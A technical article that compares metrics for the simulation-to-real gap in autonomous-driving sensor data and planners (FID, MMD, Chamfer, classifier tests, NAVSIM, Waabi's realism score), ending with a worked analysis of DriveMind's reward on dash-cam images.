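FID compares only means and covariances. For example, a feature might be −1 in daylight and +1 at night, with equal amounts of each in the real data. In a simulator that produces mostly dusk, the same feature might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The real data have the same mean and standard deviation, so FID on this feature is zero, although W1 is about 0.54. FID also needs large samples, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million different entries to estimate. Small sets produce a value well above zero even if they come from the same source.

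Lidar researchers have built their own versions, which use features from a different network. *SG-LDM* (2025) reports three, and *LiFi* (2026) reports one for point clouds and one for range images, whose pixels store distances.

Kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can register differences in the whole distribution of the features. It starts from a measure of similarity between two feature vectors x and y, called a kernel, usually

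k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of simulated images, plus the average between pairs of real images, minus twice the average between a simulated and a real image. With this kernel, the true value is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) points out that the estimate also avoids the dimension problem.

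MMD depends on the bandwidth σ, which someone has to choose. For two very tight clusters of feature vectors 0.3 apart, the squared MMD is about 1.98 with σ = 0.1 and about 0.0009 with σ = 10. An MMD reported without its kernel and bandwidth is therefore close to meaningless. The abbreviation is also ambiguous. In SG-LDM, MMD stands for minimum matching distance, an average distance from each scan to its best match in the other set. *GLiDR* (2023) uses nearly the same full name, but gives the kernel formula.

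A third option, the sliced Wasserstein distance, uses W1 again. The analyst projects all feature vectors onto a line, computes the one-dimensional W1 between the two sets of projected values, repeats this for many directions and averages the results. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the dimension problem.

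Slicing can reveal relations that marginal distributions don't show. In the camera and lidar example, with each miss coded as 1, the directions along the two axes give zero, as before, but the diagonal direction, which adds the two misses together, gives about 0.014. However, a random direction detects a small fault poorly when there are many features. If the only difference is a constant offset in one of d features, the average over all directions is about √(2/(πd)) times that offset, or 10% of it for 64 features and less than 2% for 2,048.

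### Measuring style without content

Virtual KITTI is a hard test for any image score. It uses a game engine to recreate five sequences from KITTI, a data set of real drives in Germany, and Virtual KITTI 2 recreates them with better rendering. Each virtual scene has the same cars in the same places as its original, so features that respond to content make the two look alike.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, designed a score that ignores content as far as possible. (They set FID aside because synthetic images often lack a matching real image, but FID compares whole collections and needs no matches.) Their Style Embedding Distribution Discrepancy, or SEDD, takes four steps:

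1. An early layer of an image network produces a set of channels. Each channel F_i is a grid showing how strongly one simple visual pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears at each position.
2. For every pair of channels, the program multiplies the two values at each position and adds up the products: G_ij = Σ F_i(h, w) × F_j(h, w). The result, known as a Gram matrix, shows which patterns occur together but not where.
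3. A second network compresses the matrix to 64 numbers. Training pulls images with the same label together and pushes others apart. All real images share one label, and each synthetic data set has its own.
4. SEDD₁ is the distance between the average vectors of the two data sets, and SEDD₂ is their squared MMD.

Each score below is a data set's distance from the real data. Cityscapes and nuScenes are real recordings, and SHIFT comes from the CARLA simulator.

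| Data set | Kind | Used in training | SEDD₁ | SEDD₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Real | Yes | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Cityscapes | Real | Yes | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| nuScenes | Real | No | 0.143 | 0.197 |
| SHIFT | Synthetic | No | 0.210 | 0.275 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | Synthetic | Yes | 0.275 | 0.406 |
| Virtual KITTI | Synthetic | Yes | 0.316 | 0.494 |

Both versions rate Virtual KITTI 2 as closer to reality than its predecessor, although the training labels did not indicate that it was better. General image-quality programs did worse. NIMA, for example, gave both virtual datasets 4.56 and the real KITTI only 3.73, presumably because clean renderings look like good photographs.

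Training explicitly pushed the two Virtual KITTI sets away from the real images but never did so with SHIFT. This may explain some of SHIFT's lower score, which weakens the comparison between the synthetic sets. The nuScenes row is the most useful because it shows how a real data set scores when the network has not trained on it. Its SEDD₂ score of 0.197 is closer to the score for SHIFT, a synthetic set, than to the score for KITTI.

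Step 2 sums over all positions, so moving a pedestrian from the pavement to the middle of the lane barely changes the Gram matrix. SEDD can help choose between renderers, but it contains almost no information about traffic. Yao and colleagues removed night scenes from nuScenes and SHIFT and expect extreme lighting to be difficult for the method.

### Distances between point clouds

Lidar and radar points have only a few coordinates each, so a direct comparison of two clouds is feasible. The most common measure is the Chamfer distance. For each simulated point, the program finds the nearest real point and notes the distance, then does the same from the real points to the simulated ones. In the version that *RadarGen* (2025) uses, with P the simulated cloud and Q the real one,

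CD = ½ × (average distance from P to the nearest point of Q + average distance from Q to the nearest point of P)

Chamfer values from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers define the distance differently. *A Realism Metric for Generated LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) adds the two averages without halving the sum, while GLiDR adds up squared distances without averaging them. The 2022 paper also notes that the measure needs a real scan of the same scene as a target, which newly generated scenes do not have.

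The Chamfer distance is insensitive to density because several points can share the same nearest neighbour. Suppose a real scan of a distant car has 50 points at a single position on each rear light, and the lights are 1.5 m apart. A simulated scan has 99 points at the left position and one at the right. Every point has an exact match in the other scan, so the Chamfer distance is zero. *FPSGen* (2026) adds a density-aware variant for this reason.

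The earth mover's distance is W1 with the points as the mass to be moved, so each real point can receive only its own share. In this example, 49 of the 100 points must move from one light to the other, so the distance is 0.49 × 1.5 m, or about 0.74 m. This distance takes longer to compute, and its simplest form requires clouds with the same number of points.

Radar points also have properties besides position, so RadarGen computes the Chamfer distance once on locations alone and once with two further attributes of each point. It first rescales every quantity to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 1 m on a 100 m axis counts as much as an error of 1% of an attribute's range. RadarGen also reports results separately for the boxes around cars, trucks and trailers, which keeps the empty road from dominating those results.

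In the UrbanTwin challenge, teams generated synthetic scans for a lidar at a fixed roadside site. The organisers pooled 50 synthetic scans into one cloud, drew 10,000 points from it and compared them with real points using four measures: Chamfer distance, MMD, earth mover's distance and an FID-like distance for point clouds. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, with 1 as best, and averaged the four to get a realism score. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (Kumar and Soni, 2026) reports a score of 0.951.

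Three of the four measures were nearly at their maximum. Nearly all of the missing 0.049 came from the earth mover's distance, which was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 5. The real sensor stores each pulse without a return as a point at the origin, and these make up about 31% of its points. Kumar and Soni gave their synthetic scans the same share of these points and thinned out the others until the distances of those remaining matched the real histogram. The rules allowed this, but it means the score partly measures how well a team fitted its scans to the score.

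The pooled score also depends very little on pedestrians. Each real test scan has about 19 pedestrians and roughly 15,600 points. If each pedestrian had ten points, they would make up about 1.2% of a scan. If a simulator left them out and those pulses hit a surface 5 m further back, the earth mover's distance would change by at most 0.06 m, which would lower the realism score by about 0.003. Two random draws from the same scans differed by slightly more, about 0.004. Kumar and Soni's detectors, trained only on synthetic data, reached an average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 76 for vehicles but only 45 for pedestrians on the real scans.

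### Point density over distance

A narrower measure can be more informative about one fault. Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations*, count the lidar points inside the box around a car or a pedestrian as it moves away from the sensor. For each metre of distance, they compare the average simulated count s with the average real count r:

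Density Similarity Score = 1 − average of |s − r| / r, or 0 if that is negative

They tried three set-ups of the CARLA simulator against a real lidar with 128 beams, 104 of which are packed into a narrow band around the horizon. The simplest set-up took the number of beams, the field of view and the points per second from the data sheet. It kept CARLA's default even beam spacing and scored only 0.27 for the car and 0.21 for the pedestrian. Setting each beam to its true angle raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.56. A third set-up, with 104 evenly spaced beams in the central band, also scored 0.56 for the pedestrian but only 0.66 for the car, partly because its beams missed the upper and lower parts of nearby objects.

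The formula treats errors unevenly. A simulator with half the real number of points at every distance scores 0.5, and one with twice the real number scores 0. It also leaves out distances at which the real sensor records no points. If a simulated lidar still returned points from a pedestrian at 200 m, where the real one returned none, its score would not drop, even though this kind of error gives false confidence. Degenstein and colleagues selected a single run for each combination and did not test whether the score correlates with detection performance. They recommend the method as an early check for gross mistakes, and it seems well suited to that.

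### Classifiers that separate simulated from real

All of these measures require someone to decide in advance which differences to measure. An alternative is to train a classifier on labelled examples of simulated and real data and test how well it tells them apart.

Ngo, Bauer and Resch's *Deep Evaluation Metric* (2021) is an early use of a classifier to measure shift in car radar data. They recorded a target car on a test site and reproduced the drives in CARLA with their own radar model. This gave about 159,000 real and simulated point clouds, and they used 70% of them to train a network to tell the two kinds apart. Their score is the network's confidence that a cloud is real. On a figure-of-eight drive withheld from training, the network correctly labelled 92% of the real clouds and 89% of the simulated ones.

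For that drive, Ngo and colleagues also computed the earth mover's distance and a nearest-point distance similar to Chamfer. They rescaled each measure using its own worst and best values, with 1 as the best. The simulated radar's average score was 0.90 by nearest points, 0.79 by earth mover's distance and 0.72 by the network. Because each measure was rescaled separately, these averages can't be compared with one another. The network had identified almost nine in ten simulated clouds as simulated, yet its average of 0.72 looks fairly good.

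The changes during the drive are more informative. The simulator produced too many points when the car was close and too few when it was far away. The network's score fell in both close passes, the nearest-point score fell clearly in only one, and the earth mover's score fell clearly in neither. None of the three scores fell noticeably when the car was far away and points were missing.

A classifier's accuracy also has an exact statistical meaning, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, from 0 to 1. (KS is the same thing restricted to events of the form "the value is at most x", so it can never be larger.) With equal numbers of examples from each source, the best possible classifier has an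 accuracy of

½ + ½ × total variation

An actual classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its true accuracy a gives only a lower limit on the total variation, which is at least 2a − 1. If the accuracy is 75%, the total variation is at least 0.5. If the accuracy is 50%, the lower limit is 0, and a better classifier might still separate the two sources completely. A safety argument that relies on the two sources being similar needs an upper limit, which the classifier's accuracy doesn't provide.

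Lu and colleagues applied the test to road recordings from different weeks and different regions, always with the same software version. They had about 177,000 segments, each 10 to 15 seconds long, in which another vehicle cuts in. They used a network to compress each segment to 64 numbers and a classifier to distinguish the two sources.

| Comparison of real recordings | Accuracy | Lower limit on total variation |
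|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, same region | 53.3% | 0.067 |
| Different regions, same week | 66.5% | 0.330 |

These figures carry sampling error, because with 4,000 test segments the accuracy is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way. They also provide the kind of baseline that one-dimensional scores need. With this representation, a simulator that differed from one region's recordings by 0.3 would be about as far from them as another region's recordings are. Lu and colleagues leave the comparison of simulated with real data to future work.

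The classifier can also show where two data sets differ. For each segment, the method finds the nearest neighbours among the 64-number vectors and averages the classifier's probabilities for them. If the two weeks are equally common in that neighbourhood, the average should be close to one half. The method then counts how many neighbours come from each week and tests the split as if each neighbour were a coin toss. If 65 out of 100 neighbours came from the second week, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 0.4% of the time. Because the method tests thousands of neighbourhoods, it applies a correction to limit the share of false alarms. The differences it found between weeks were easy to interpret: more U-turns on a changed test route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down.

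This step of the method applies only to moderate shifts, with accuracies between about 51% and 60%. The difference is hard to distinguish from noise at lower accuracies, and nearly every neighbourhood is unbalanced at higher ones.

Lu and colleagues compared their classifier test with KS, MMD and W1 on artificial data with a single variable. All four tests found no difference between identical distributions, and all four detected a change in which a narrow cluster replaced 10% of the data. The classifier, MMD and W1 each gave the same p-value for this small change as for a much larger one, because 60 to 80 random relabellings cannot produce a p-value below about 0.012. Classifier accuracy did rise, from 53.1% for the small change to 64.9% for the larger one, and Lu and colleagues count this in its favour.

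This is more a reason to avoid p-values than to use classifiers, because KS and W1 also measure the size of a shift. The p-value reported for KS implies a statistic of about 0.064. The classifier's accuracy of 53.1% gives a lower limit of 0.062 on the total variation, whose true value is just under 0.1. So the classifier was no more sensitive than KS with one quantity. Its advantages are that it also works with 64 quantities and can locate the difference.

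### How the representation changes the verdict

The measured distance between KITTI and Virtual KITTI depends on which layer of a network the analyst uses. Yao and colleagues plotted features from both data sets and found that the images grouped by data set in the early layers and by scene in the deep layers. A distance on the early features would be large because the virtual textures don't match the real ones, while a distance on the deep features would be small because the virtual street has the same cars and trees as the real one.

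Two measures can disagree about which simulated images are closer to real ones, even when both use the same representation. Yao and colleagues also scored CARLA images after a program had restyled them to resemble either KITTI or Cityscapes. The Cityscapes style was closer to real images by the distance between averages (0.135, against 0.172 for the KITTI style), but the KITTI style was closer by MMD, computed on the same 64 numbers (0.158 against 0.170).

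File format details can matter more than either. Lidar files often store the brightness of each return in a column next to its coordinates. If a simulator writes zero for every brightness, a classifier that reads this column separates simulated from real scans perfectly, and the total variation is 1. Without the column, the same classifier might do little better than chance. The result without brightness is the relevant one for a detector that never reads it.

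The length of the feature vector also affects which regions the method finds. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 10 and with 128 numbers per segment instead of 64. The overall test detected a shift every time, with accuracies between 54% and 56%. But the regions found with 10 numbers had almost no overlap with the original ones, and with 128 numbers the method found no regions. An engineer who had started with 128 numbers would have known that the two sets of recordings differed, but not which segments to examine.

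## Testing a simulation-trained component on real recordings

A shift score describes the data a component receives, but the safety argument also needs evidence that the component gives the same outputs on simulated data as on real data. Engineers can test this more directly by running the component on recordings of real drives. Most of these tests are open-loop, meaning the component's outputs do not affect the data it receives next, as they would in a closed-loop test.

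### Scoring a detector against real labels

To test a detector, engineers run it on real images or lidar scans and compare the boxes it puts around vehicles and pedestrians with boxes that human annotators drew. A detection counts as correct if the two boxes overlap enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At a threshold of 0.7, a box of the right size for a 4.5 m car fails if it is more than about 0.8 m too far forward. Average precision (AP) combines in one number the share of labelled objects the detector finds (recall) and the share of its detections that are correct (precision).

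A good result supports a claim about detection in places, traffic and weather like those in the recordings. A poor result may have causes other than the simulator. Kumar and Soni's score of 45 for pedestrians on real scans may reflect poorly simulated pedestrians, or pedestrians may simply be hard to detect with that lidar. Training the same detector on real scans from the same site would help show which explanation is right. AP counts a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one missed in the car's path.

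### Comparing a policy's actions with the driver's

Engineers can also feed a recording to a driving policy, frame by frame, and compare its output with what the human driver did. If the policy outputs a steering angle, they usually compute the mean squared difference from the driver's angle. If it outputs a planned path, they measure the distance between the planned position and the driver's position at fixed times ahead. This distance is called the L2 error or displacement error. The policy's output doesn't affect the next frame, which always comes from the recording. The test of DriveMind, the simulation-trained system in the next section, also replays single steps this way.

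A low error shows that the policy imitates the driver in the situations the driver got into. It is weak evidence of good driving, because many actions can be acceptable. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that such scores often penalise valid alternatives. A safe action and a dangerous one can also get the same score. In an example from *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025), merging left and merging right have the same L2 error, but one hits a car in the next lane.

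A driving policy can score well on open-loop tests without any view of the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a small network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration. This is probably because, in most recorded driving, the car keeps moving much as it did a moment before.

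### How a small error grows

Suppose a policy steers a car 0.5° to the left of the lane's direction at 20 m/s. The car drifts sideways at 20 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.17 m/s, and is 0.87 m off course after 5 seconds. If the car is 1.8 m wide and started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it had 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it has reached the lane line.

An open-loop test resets the car to the driver's recorded position at every frame, so errors don't accumulate. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, reports L2 errors one and two seconds ahead. A policy whose only fault was this drift would average 0.26 m on that measure, far better than the 0.89 m of the best system in the benchmark's comparison. On the road, the policy would leave its lane unless it steered back as it approached the lane line. The test can't show whether it would make that correction, because the recording contains no images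 of the car approaching the line.

The order of the errors matters as much as their size. If the heading error is still 0.5° but switches randomly between left and right ten times a second, the car is typically only about 0.12 m off course after 5 seconds, although both policies have the same mean squared error. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, likewise note that uncorrelated noise may cause only a slight wobble, while a lasting bias to one side leads to a crash.

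### Scoring a few seconds of driving

The NAVSIM benchmark tests a planner's output for longer than a single step but does not run a full closed loop. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the planner receives real sensor data and returns one path for the next 4 seconds. A program moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The score is

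NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Each runs from 0 to 1. A path that is perfect except for a progress of 0.8 scores 0.92, and one that causes a collision can score 0. The planner loses nothing merely for choosing a different path from the driver's.

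A high score is evidence that the planned path would have been safe for 4 seconds if everyone else had behaved as recorded. After 4 seconds, the drifting car would be 0.70 m off course but still inside its lane, so it could score close to 1. Wang and colleagues also point out that a car can cut in just ahead of a recorded vehicle without penalty, because that vehicle doesn't brake or swerve in response.

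NAVSIM's second version tries to reduce these weaknesses. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its two test sets, navtest and navhard. Navtest has 12,146 real scenarios. Navhard starts with 244 difficult real scenarios and continues with 4,164 synthetic ones, about 17 for each real one, in which other traffic can react. The synthetic images come from 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to real photographs, so that a computer can render it from new viewpoints.

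Tian and colleagues used the same technique to make extra training scenes and added them to real training data. Planners trained on the combined data scored up to 8.6 points higher on navhard and up to 2.9 points higher on navtest. The navtest gain is clearer evidence that simulated training data help on real images, because part of the navhard gain may come from the planners having trained on Gaussian-splatting images like those in the navhard test.

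### How well recorded-data scores predict driving

Several groups have measured how closely open-loop scores follow closed-loop results by computing the correlation between them across many driving systems. Its absolute value ranges from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), and its sign is negative when the open-loop score measures error.

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. For the half of the networks that scored better on recorded drives, they compared steering error on those drives with the share of 25 trips each network completed in an unfamiliar town. The correlation was 0.39. Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its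 average error.

Adding two cameras to the recordings, facing 30° to the left and right, helped more than changing the formula. The correlation rose to 0.77, presumably because the extra images resemble those recorded when a car is pointing off course. Without these cameras, the best formula reached 0.65. It classifies steering as left, straight or right and counts the frames in which the network's class differs from the driver's. A formula that added up errors over successive frames, which should catch a drift, brought no improvement.

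Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated the comparison in 2025 on 36 longer CARLA routes with 82 variants of a more modern system. They used the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The left-straight-right formula's correlation with driving performance fell to 0.22. Another of the 2018 formulas, which counts frames where the error exceeds 10% of the driver's steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

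Aich and colleagues' own formula reached 0.69. It runs each network several times with random parts switched off and gives more weight to frames in which the outputs disagree. Its weights were fitted, so it may do less well on new systems. They also tested it on small robot cars. It beat the older formulas in short, staged scenarios, but on longer outdoor routes a plain average of steering and throttle errors followed the driving score more closely. They leave full-size vehicles to future work.

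Wang and colleagues instead collected published results for systems that had both a NAVSIM score on real recordings and a driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. They compared the two scores using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the systems.

| Study | Score on recorded data | Closed-loop measure | Systems | Correlation (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | Trips completed | Better half of 45 | 0.39 |
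| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | Better half of 45 | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | Left-straight-right errors | Driving score | 82 | 0.22 |
| Aich and colleagues | Uncertainty-weighted error | Driving score | 82 | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | L2 error | Driving score | 7 | 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM score | Driving score | 8 | 0.90 |
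| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM collision part only | Driving score | 8 | 0.45 |

The value of 0.14 follows from the individual results that Wang and colleagues list, but they report 0.36 in their text. With seven systems, neither figure is statistically significant. The 0.90 is significant, but with eight systems its rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

Even a perfect correlation with the driving score would be weak evidence about collision rates. Under Bench2Drive's rules, a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes its route scores 50 out of 100, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision result on NAVSIM, ranked fifth of eight on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the version of the rules they used for this comparison doesn't include those penalties in the driving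 score. Timeouts may still explain part of the result. The collision results also range only from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, so any ranking by them is unstable.

Open-loop scores seem better at finding very bad systems than at ranking good ones. In DriveE2E's comparison of five systems, the one with the largest L2 error also drove worst, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best. The scores may also be more useful for comparing systems of the same design. Wang and colleagues cite a technical report from Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as models of one design got larger, but this relation did not hold across designs. A company comparing successive versions of its own planner may therefore find a replay test more informative than public rankings suggest. The 2026 survey recommends reporting at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop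 test with reactive traffic.

Every closed-loop result here comes from a simulator, except those from the small robot cars. The correlations therefore describe how well recordings predict driving in simulation, not on the road.

### Running the same software on a log and its copy

In a paired reconstruction, engineers build a simulated copy of a recorded drive, with the same road and vehicles in the same places. They run the same software on both and compare the outputs moment by moment. This tests the simulator more directly than a comparison with a human driver does. If the outputs match, the simulated sensor data are good enough for that software in those scenes, whether or not the software drives well.

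Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, did this for lidar at Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks. They recorded twenty 20-second stretches of a California highway, less than seven minutes in all, with three spinning lidars. At each moment, their software used half a second of real or simulated scans to detect the surrounding vehicles, predict their movements and plan a path for the next 5 seconds. The test was open-loop, meaning the car never carried out these plans.

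To measure detection agreement, they treated the software's detections on the real scans as correct labels and computed the AP of its detections on the simulated scans. A value of 1 means identical detections. The plan gap is the distance between the two planned positions 5 seconds ahead. They describe it in metres, but the printed formula sums squared distances, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the absolute values.

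To find out which sensor effects mattered, researchers switched some off in the simulator and corrected others with points from the real scan of the same scene. These corrections show what a perfect model of an effect could achieve, but they can't be used to simulate a new scene, because there is no real scan of it.

| Simulated lidar | Difference in AP against human labels | Detection agreement | Plan gap |
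|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.047 | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Without motion blur | 0.20 | 0.49 | 4.62 |
| Evenly spaced beams | 0.04 | 0.73 | 3.35 |
| Real multiple echoes added | 0.044 | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Points missing from the real scan removed | 0.035 | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| The same points removed, remaining ranges corrected | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Motion blur had by far the largest effect among the settings Manivasagam and colleagues switched off. A spinning lidar takes about 0.1 seconds for one sweep, and a vehicle at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. A simulator without motion blur freezes every vehicle at its final position for the whole sweep, so it can misplace a vehicle at that speed by up to 3 m, far more than the 0.8 m at which a detection starts to fail. Manivasagam and colleagues noted that most lidar simulators in research at the time ignored motion blur.

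Multiple echoes occur when part of a lidar pulse bounces off one surface and the rest off another. They made up only about 5% of the points, but adding them reduced the plan gap by about a sixth. Removing the points that the real lidar had missed made the scans more alike, but the outputs agreed slightly less. Removing those points and also correcting the ranges gave the best result in the table. A team that uses a shift score to improve one sensor effect at a time could therefore make its simulator worse for the software it wants to test.

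The study also shows that equal average performance is a weak test of a simulator, because the software's AP may be the same on a real scan and a simulated one even if it misses a motorcycle on the first and a van on the second. One corrected version of the simulator had a slightly larger difference in AP than the standard version (0.056 against 0.047), although its results agreed better with those on the real scans, with a detection agreement of 0.83 and a plan gap of 2.50. Detection agreement is also an imperfect predictor of plan agreement. When the team replaced some of the reconstructed vehicles with models made by artists, detection agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but the plan gap also fell, to 3.06. The team suggests that the vehicles directly ahead and behind, which matter most for planning, may have been more accurate.

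Each moment happened only once, so there is no second real scan of it for measuring how much the plan would vary from sensor noise alone. Repeated radar recordings can provide such a baseline from comparing real scans with each other, but this comparison lacks one.

### Waabi's realism score

In 2025, Waabi announced that its simulator had reached a "realism score" of 99.7%. Urtasun (2025), Waabi's founder and one of the researchers behind the lidar study, explains the method in *Simulator realism*. She argues against comparing overall distributions of behaviour, such as how often a truck brakes hard. The frequencies might match even if the truck brakes for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for pieces of tyre on the real highway.

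Waabi's test is a closed-loop paired reconstruction. Engineers take a real drive under the control of Waabi's software, copy its opening moments into the simulator and let the same software release drive on from there. The other vehicles react, and the run lasts for some tens of seconds. The engineers then compare the truck's simulated and real paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

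The post does not define "relative distance". In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun explains the figure as an error of at most 10 cm over 30 m of driving, which is about 0.3%. The same article says Waabi compares many thousands of snippets of around 20 seconds each. If the error stays at 0.3% over a whole snippet at 30 m/s, the simulated truck ends up 1.8 m from the real one after 600 m. An error of 1.8 m gives the same score whether it is along the lane, which means arriving 0.06 seconds early or late, or sideways, which is about half a lane.

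Urtasun's post shows five examples, all involving lane changes or merging traffic, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. On average, they fall 0.58 points short of 100%, about twice the overall shortfall of 0.3 points. The full set probably contains a lot of steady highway driving, which is easier to match. The simulator could also be badly wrong in rare conditions without lowering the average much.

The post doesn't give the number of scenarios or the spread of the results, and it reports no outside check. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist of the rival company Wayve, called 99.7% a strong result in the TTNews article but added that "without technical details, its significance is unclear". Sharkey's *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation* reports that Waabi is offering regulators access to the simulator, which could make an independent check possible. Until someone outside the company publishes one,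 the figure is a developer's claim about its own product. The test design is still stronger than an open-loop test because the truck's errors can accumulate.

### Situations that recordings leave out

A recording shows the road only from the path the driver took. Aich and colleagues describe real driving data as almost entirely uneventful, with few near-collisions or pedestrians stepping out suddenly. Competent drivers also correct small errors before they grow, so the recordings rarely show the situations a faulty policy would reach a few seconds after its first mistake.

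If a driver's sideways position follows a bell curve around the middle of the lane with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the car is 0.87 m or more to the left in about 7 frames per million, or one frame every four hours at ten frames a second. The policy with the 0.5° error drifts that far in 5 seconds. Real recordings contain more frames from near the lane line than this, but most probably come from deliberate lane changes, in which the driver keeps going across the line. A policy that has drifted there by mistake should steer back, but steering back would count as an error when compared with the driver's action.

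Like tests on real recordings, shift scores can miss problems in situations that the data rarely include. If people drove the real car and the simulated data imitate their driving, both data sets have few frames from the edge of the lane. The simulator could render those views badly with little effect on the score.

Developers have several ways to fill in the missing situations. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the steering in 10% of their training data so that the expert program had to recover. In their tests, they also used side cameras for a similar purpose. Tian and colleagues moved the car up to 2 m sideways and 20 m along the road in their reconstructed scenes, and turned it by up to 20°. They took suitable responses from either recorded human manoeuvres or a planning program. Waabi adds virtual traffic, which can include dangerous vehicles, to the sensor data of a real truck on a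 real road.

Except for side cameras and deliberate steering errors on a real vehicle, these methods rely on simulated sensor data where real data are scarce. Tian and colleagues discard reconstructions with poor image quality, but measuring that quality requires a real photograph of the same view, and the cameras recorded only the driver's route. To check the view from the edge of the lane, someone has to drive a real car there, on a closed track or with a safety driver ready to take over.

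## A worked case: DriveMind's reward scores on dash-cam images

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses W1 and KS to argue that part of a simulation-trained driving system carries over to real roads. The researchers trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator, then computed one part of its reward on 10,000 real dash-cam images. Between the simulated and real rewards, W1 was 0.028 and KS was 0.105, and they concluded that the two distributions "closely align". The paper gives enough detail to check that conclusion and work out what the two scores measured.

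### How the policy learns

DriveMind uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and gradually becomes more likely to take those that earn more reward. The policy trained for a million steps, all in CARLA's Town 2, which the documentation describes as a small town whose roads meet at simple T-junctions.

At each step, the policy receives a bird's-eye-view segmentation, a map-like picture that marks the lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles around the car. In simulation, this picture combines camera and lidar data. The policy also receives the car's speed, steering angle and rate of turn, and the next ten points of its route. The policy then outputs a steering command and a throttle or brake command.

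The reward for each step is a weighted sum of four terms. The first is for progress on the driving task. The second multiplies four factors, for speed, lane centring, heading and stability, so it is zero if any factor is zero. The third compares the current picture with short written phrases, and the fourth does something similar with a prediction of the next picture.

The test on real images concerns only the third term:

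r = ½ cos(v, u_ideal) − ½ cos(v, u_present)

Here v is a vector that CLIP computes from the segmentation. CLIP is a network trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The other two vectors come from an "ideal" phrase, which describes what should happen, such as "no collisions occur", and a "present" phrase, which describes a hazard, such as "the car is about to crash". The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If the cosine is 0.40 for the ideal phrase and 0.14 for the present phrase, the reward is 0.13. A negative reward means the segmentation is closer to the hazard phrase.

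*VLM-RL* (2024) had already presented a driving reward based on images and language goals. According to Wasif and colleagues, its formula uses the same contrast, but with fixed phrases. DriveMind adds a second, smaller model that writes new phrases when the scene differs enough from recent ones.

In Town 2, the trained policy averaged 19.4 km/h and finished 97% of its episodes without a collision, compared with 93% for VLM-RL. Both figures are means over three training runs. The paper names four other towns for testing but reports driving results only for Town 2, where the policy trained.

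### From a dash-cam frame to a reward

The real images come from a collection of 100,000 forty-second videos that tens of thousands of American drivers uploaded. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, set aside 10,000 of these videos for validation and labelled one frame in each. Wasif and colleagues used 10,000 images from this part of the collection, presumably those labelled frames. Their test has four steps:

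1. A program converts each frame into a bird's-eye-view segmentation of 224 × 224 pixels.
2. The policy takes a single control step using this picture.
3. CLIP converts the picture into a vector, and the formula above gives the reward.
4. W1 and KS compare the 10,000 real rewards with rewards from Town 2.

| | Town 2 (simulated) | BDD100K (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.130 | 0.118 |
| Standard deviation | 0.080 | 0.085 |
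| Frames with positive reward | 88.0% | 77.4% |
| Frames with negative reward | 12.0% | 22.6% |

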